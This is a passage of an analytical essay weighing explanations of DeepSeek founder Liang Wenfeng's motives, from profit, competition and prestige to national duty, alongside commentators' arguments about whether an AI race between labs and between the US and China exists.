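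But the fortune is weak evidence of what Liang wanted in 2023, because investors put that value on DeepSeek three years later. A company's legal form also shows only what its owner is free to do. In the full Chinese transcript of the investor meeting, which nobody has confirmed, Liang says that the first few dozen employees never thought about getting rich or going public, and wouldn't have joined if they had. He adds that "other temptations" appeared once the sums became very large. He could speak frankly because the investors had already committed their money.

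DeepSeek's recent conduct also fits poorly with Liang's remark about 5 percent and 1 percent. Its API had a gross margin of almost 83 percent in early 2026, and the company then raised its prices. Liang was talking about a share of the market's profit, not a margin, so he didn't strictly contradict himself, but customers may not have seen the pricing as restrained.

Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports a less flattering theory from DeepSeek's own chatbot. When someone told it to play a journalist with one question for Liang, it asked whether his cost advantage was really financial arbitrage, meaning that DeepSeek had shrunk its models or used chips that High-Flyer had bought cheaply, without any real advance in method. Neither explanation fits V3. The model was very large, and DeepSeek calculated the famous $5.6 million from an assumed rental price, so buying chips cheaply couldn't have lowered that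 figure.

Some commentators see 2026 as the year Liang gave up his principles. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) says the first funding round broke his rule of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization." This overstates the change, because in 2024 Liang had said only that he had no short-term plans to raise money, and he had never ruled out selling products.

In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang tells investors that many great companies pursued something beyond profit and did better commercially because of it. An admirer could quote this as evidence of idealism, and a critic could quote it as proof that he thinks idealism is profitable. Both could be right, so his words don't establish whether he was after profit.

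### What competition does to a founder's plans

Some left-wing critics think Liang's intentions hardly matter. In *Intensifying AI Competition*, a talk to a South Korean socialist group, the astrophysicist Cristiano Sabiu argued that competition "forces every firm to keep investing, regardless of the social consequences." On this view, a firm that stops investing falls behind on cost or quality, loses customers and can't pay for its next model. Firms with less greedy owners then shrink or disappear, and the ones that remain behave as if their owners were greedy.

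This pressure works by threatening a lab's revenue, and for years DeepSeek had almost none. High-Flyer could keep the lab running even if every customer left. Stargate is a private investment plan, but Sabiu's talk also describes it as a subsidy that Altman was seeking from the government. This makes American AI companies look more dependent on the state than the plan shows.

Sabiu could reply that competition reached DeepSeek in another way. According to War on the Rocks, an American publication on national security, China's frontier AI companies are all within a two-hour flight of one another, and companies such as ByteDance and Tencent have offered millions to rivals' researchers. DeepSeek lost staff to such offers, and it also needed more compute than High-Flyer could comfortably buy. In early 2025 ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider predicted that Chinese cloud companies would approach DeepSeek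 and that Liang might not turn down the extra computing power. Tencent became the largest outside investor in the June 2026 round, though its shares carry no votes.

Sabiu's argument describes DeepSeek fairly well in 2026, but it can't explain why the lab built R1, which the lab released more than a year before it sold any shares. A rich patron can protect a lab from the market for a while, and DeepSeek's patron protected it long enough for it to change the industry.

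Other writers welcomed DeepSeek as competition. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *DeepSeek's disruption of the AI industry is about market, not great-power, competition*, describes an ingenious start-up challenging an oligopoly. She argues that Nvidia and the big cloud companies had little reason to make AI cheap, because they profit when AI needs more computing and own stakes in many of the labs that buy that computing. Chinese labs had a strong reason to cut costs because export controls kept the best chips from them.

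Zhang's account explains why Chinese labs worked so hard on efficiency, but it probably understates American labs' work on it. As Amodei argued, they were becoming more efficient too, but they put the savings into better models. Zhang also needs the US-China rivalry to explain the chip shortage, so market competition can't be the full explanation.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2025) argues in *Cloud capital vs AI* that DeepSeek hurt OpenAI but not Amazon. He regards ChatGPT as a commodity that a cheaper rival can undercut, whereas Amazon's Alexa learns to win its users' trust and then steers them to products on which Amazon can keep up to 40 percent of the price. Obsolete's *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* describes companies that sell only AI as racing to make a profit before their products become commodities, and says DeepSeek put that profit further off.

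The explanations from Varoufakis and Obsolete don't depend on Liang's motives, because rivals have to respond to his prices whatever his reasons, as they did in the price war of 2024.

### Recognition for the work, silence about the people

In early 2025, ChinaTalk took Liang at his word. It argued that DeepSeek "isn't a government front" because the company behaved so differently from state-backed industry, and that its young staff cared about something other than money. Liang had compared their work to a 50-kilometer walk, which is physically exhausting but spiritually satisfying.

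Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, described the same enthusiasm as more competitive. In his account, many Chinese engineers are thrilled when a Silicon Valley company uses their open-source code, and will fix its bugs for free. They know that people in the West often assume Chinese technology is stolen, so they want to make something good enough for foreigners to take. He called this "some nationalism, some engineering pride."

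Liang's childhood may help explain why recognition mattered to him. His father taught at a primary school in Guangdong. In the 1990s, when money was easy to make there, other parents came to the house to argue that studying was useless. Liang told this story in the 2024 interview, published in English as The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025). He hoped people would change their minds once society began to celebrate those who succeeded at deep technical innovation.

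One objection is that Liang avoids celebrity. According to ChinaTalk, he insisted to investors that DeepSeek was made up of "regular people" and said he did not want individual researchers glorified. The DoNews columnist found this modesty hard to believe from someone who had described hiring from the best universities. But Liang's anger at the leak of his remarks suggests that he does dislike attention.

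But scientists can want their peers' respect without wanting fame. DeepSeek's researchers put their names on its papers and took R1 through peer review at Nature. Liang also had a practical reason to keep them out of the news, since rivals were trying to hire them. Publishing openly while avoiding publicity is therefore compatible with the prestige explanation, but it fits the curiosity explanation almost as well.

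The curiosity explanation has a different problem, because satisfying curiosity doesn't require beating anyone. Someone who only wondered whether language models could lead to AGI might wait for OpenAI to find out. Liang could answer that OpenAI hides its methods, so anyone who wants to understand them has to build a similar model. He also believes that better AI speeds up research, which gives even a lab with no rivals a reason to hurry.

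These are good reasons to build strong models, but they don't explain why Liang also set a target for how closely DeepSeek should follow the American leaders.

### Calling DeepSeek a national champion

Several writers credit the Chinese state with DeepSeek's success. In a February 2025 article that Asia Times republished, the scholar Peter Bloom described China's "scrappy" start-ups as products of major state investment in AI infrastructure. Friends of Socialist China's *China’s DeepSeek AI scores important victory against US tech hegemony* relays the argument that planned state investment works much better than relying on private technology giants. Socialism Today's *DeepSeek and the AI ‘arms race’* acknowledges that Liang was the main funder but gives more weight to the Communist Party's power to direct research across the economy.

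The editors of the Beijing Cultural Review contrasted DeepSeek with America's "runaway tech capital" in an essay introduced in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*. They argued that DeepSeek's modest resources proved innovation didn't depend on huge sums, and that socialism could help protect society as AI spread. Jeffrey Ding, who runs ChinAI, found some of their comparisons too crude.

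A private fund paid for the lab, which complicates all of these accounts. People's World's *Is DeepSeek China's Sputnik moment?*, also from the left, describes Liang as "a hedge fund financier and capitalist," which makes him an odd example to use in a case against capital. The argument about modest resources is also weaker now that DeepSeek has raised about 150 billion yuan, in 2026.

Timing is another difficulty. The investor Jennifer Zhu Scott wrote in *DeepSeek's success will undermine the US-China tech war* that Liang "has become a local champion," and Sun called him "now a national hero," but both were describing his reputation after R1. Provincial governments hadn't planned DeepSeek's success, but War on the Rocks reports that more than 30 of them have since backed rival AI companies, hoping to claim credit for the next DeepSeek.

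However, Liang could have been motivated by national duty before he was labeled a national champion. In 2024, before most officials had noticed him, he was already talking about China's duty to contribute to technology. By 2026, according to ChinaTalk, he had "somewhat settled into the national-champion role," although he didn't want to be openly part of "China, Inc."

In *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment*, the writer Kenan Malik (2025) suggests that people would have celebrated DeepSeek without the global uproar if "geeks at a US university" had created it. The model would have been just as good and cheap, so the uproar is better evidence of how foreigners see China than of what Liang was trying to do.

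### Whether DeepSeek wants to slow down

Some people who worry about AI safety saw DeepSeek as a sign that no company could still control the pace of AI development. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned about the race while R1 was making headlines. Improve the News' *Ex-OpenAI Safety Lead Warns of 'Risky' AI Race* states the general argument that competitive pressure "forces even responsible companies to accelerate development dangerously."

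Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in the Spectator that other teams could easily copy DeepSeek's method because its training code was simple. Without restrictions, he argued, any American advance would reach other countries, including hostile ones, within a few months. He concluded that no country could keep a lead for long and that the only way forward was a global ban on developing dangerous AGI.

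Others drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. The New York Times opinion essay *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* argued that containing AI was never going to be possible, least of all by restricting chips. A Chinese engineer wrote, in a viral reply to Amodei that ChinaTalk translated, that the world had entered "an irreversible era of large-scale AI competition," and seemed unconcerned by it.

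American leads may be temporary, but not all of them are as short as Leahy's "few months." That figure fits R1, which came out 130 days after o1-preview. It fits V4 less well, since CAISI and Liang both put the gap at eight months or more.

A bigger problem with calling this a coordination trap is that Liang isn't known to have said he would like a general slowdown. He told investors that he founded DeepSeek out of great goodwill towards the world, and that he saw no ceiling to the scaling of language models. ChinaTalk suggested that his silence about the dangers of AGI might mean he was less worried about them.

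As a Chinese founder, Liang may have had to be careful about what he said, but politics probably didn't stop him from mentioning safety. Chen Deli, one of his researchers, talked about the dangers of AI at a government-backed conference in 2025. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one commentator takes a phrase in Xi's 2026 speech as a hint that Xi may worry about safety flaws in the design of AI models.

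If Liang isn't worried, other labs may still be stuck in the race because of him. Suppose that in the two-lab example from the first section, one lab still believes in the danger but the other thinks the chance of disaster is zero.

| Expected payoff, as each lab sees it | Worried lab | Unworried lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 | 6 |
| Both fast | 4.2 | 6 |
| This lab fast, the other careful | 7.36 | 9.2 |
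| This lab careful, the other fast | 2.24 | 2.8 |

The unworried lab goes fast whatever the other does. The worried lab then does better by going fast too, but its payoff is 4.2 instead of 6. It would sign an agreement to slow down, but the unworried lab expects 6 with or without one, and so has nothing to gain by signing.

Adler and Leahy could therefore be right that DeepSeek made restraint harder for labs that want it, even if DeepSeek wasn't caught in the same trap. An offer of mutual restraint might persuade a lab that feared the race, but Liang would first need to believe the danger was real or have some other reason to accept a limit.

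### The case that there is no race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubts the premise behind much of this debate. One of his co-authors set out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the central argument at length. In outline it is:

1. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.
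2. American companies and officials say that China is trying to reach AGI first and gain a decisive advantage.
3. Chinese policy mostly treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, to spread through the economy. The country's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and the government hasn't gathered the country's compute for an attempt to build it.
4. Many of the people promoting the story of a race benefit from it, through investment, contracts or lighter regulation.
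5. The race to AGI that does exist is therefore mostly among American companies.

American officials and executives quickly fit DeepSeek into the story of an AI race with China. David Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, although Trump had revoked it the same day R1 came out. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes a Palantir executive who told analysts a few weeks later that the "real lesson" was that "we are at war with China." Such claims predate DeepSeek. Transformer recounts a report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

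The fourth step adds little to the argument by itself, because people can profit from saying something true. The argument depends on what China's government and companies do, and the events of 2026 are relevant to that.

| Part of the argument | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's government isn't aiming for AGI | The Five-Year Plan released in March said only that China would explore paths to general AI |
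| It hasn't concentrated resources on one effort | Its AI fund supplied about 2 percent of DeepSeek's first round, and Liang complained that China spread its resources too thin |
| Chinese labs spend far less than American ones | DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in two rounds, but by Liang's estimate it had about a twentieth of the American leaders' computing power |
| The race is mostly among American companies | DeepSeek set itself a maximum distance behind the American leaders, and it reportedly sought money because of Anthropic's Mythos |

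The claims about the Chinese government are fairly well supported. Officials became much more involved with DeepSeek after R1, but none of their known actions amount to a program to reach AGI before the United States.

The claim about companies has held up less well. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. DeepSeek has since raised more than $13 billion, though American companies spend hundreds of billions on data centers. DeepSeek is also trying to stay close to OpenAI and Anthropic.

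If people ignore the argument, it might also stop being true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* answers Ó hÉigeartaigh that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned that the story could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Against racing to AGI*, from July 2025, also held that no race to AGI was under way but noted that the rhetoric was moving towards one. By contrast, *AI and Global Security* (2026) counts two "barely controlled" races, one among perhaps five companies and one between the two superpowers.

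Ó hÉigeartaigh and the commentators who see two races agree that companies are racing. They disagree about whether governments are racing too, and DeepSeek is poor evidence on that point because the Chinese government didn't build it.

Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, ask whether the contest is now between open and closed models rather than between countries. That division explains DeepSeek's effect on prices, but it doesn't make DeepSeek an ally of other labs that release open models. Moonshot and Zhipu also publish their weights, and they compete with DeepSeek for customers and researchers.

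### One founder and one fund

Even a perfect account of DeepSeek would be limited evidence about other labs. Liang both founded the lab and controlled its money, so nobody can tell how much of its behavior came from the absence of outside investors and how much from his character. A greedier founder with the same fund might have pushed products from the start, and Liang might have behaved much as he did even with outside investors, if he could have found patient ones.

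ChinaTalk draws a partial comparison between Liang and Demis Hassabis, who also wanted to build AGI and cared little for business. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google to get resources for his research, but ended up without the final say over what the lab produced. He resigned from Google in August 2026 to work on drug discovery. Liang kept control much longer because he had his own money. That suggests funding matters, but the two labs also differed in country, size and age, so the comparison can't show how much it matters.

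DeepSeek also always had profit-seeking rivals. It learned from OpenAI's o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing, and it used chips that Nvidia had developed for paying customers. Its success shows that a lab without investors could keep up with companies that had them, but not how fast AI would advance if every lab had a patron like High-Flyer, because o1 might not have existed in that case.

People are also more likely to study labs that succeed. If other rich patrons quietly funded AI labs that moved slowly, few journalists would have written about them. As a group, labs with funders who don't demand quick returns might look much less hurried than DeepSeek.

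Comparing the lab before and after it took outside money doesn't solve these problems, because too much changed at once. Within a few months of 2026, DeepSeek received most of its computing power, sold its first shares, gained a state investor and faced stronger models from Anthropic and Moonshot. Its releases then came faster, and any of those changes could be the reason.
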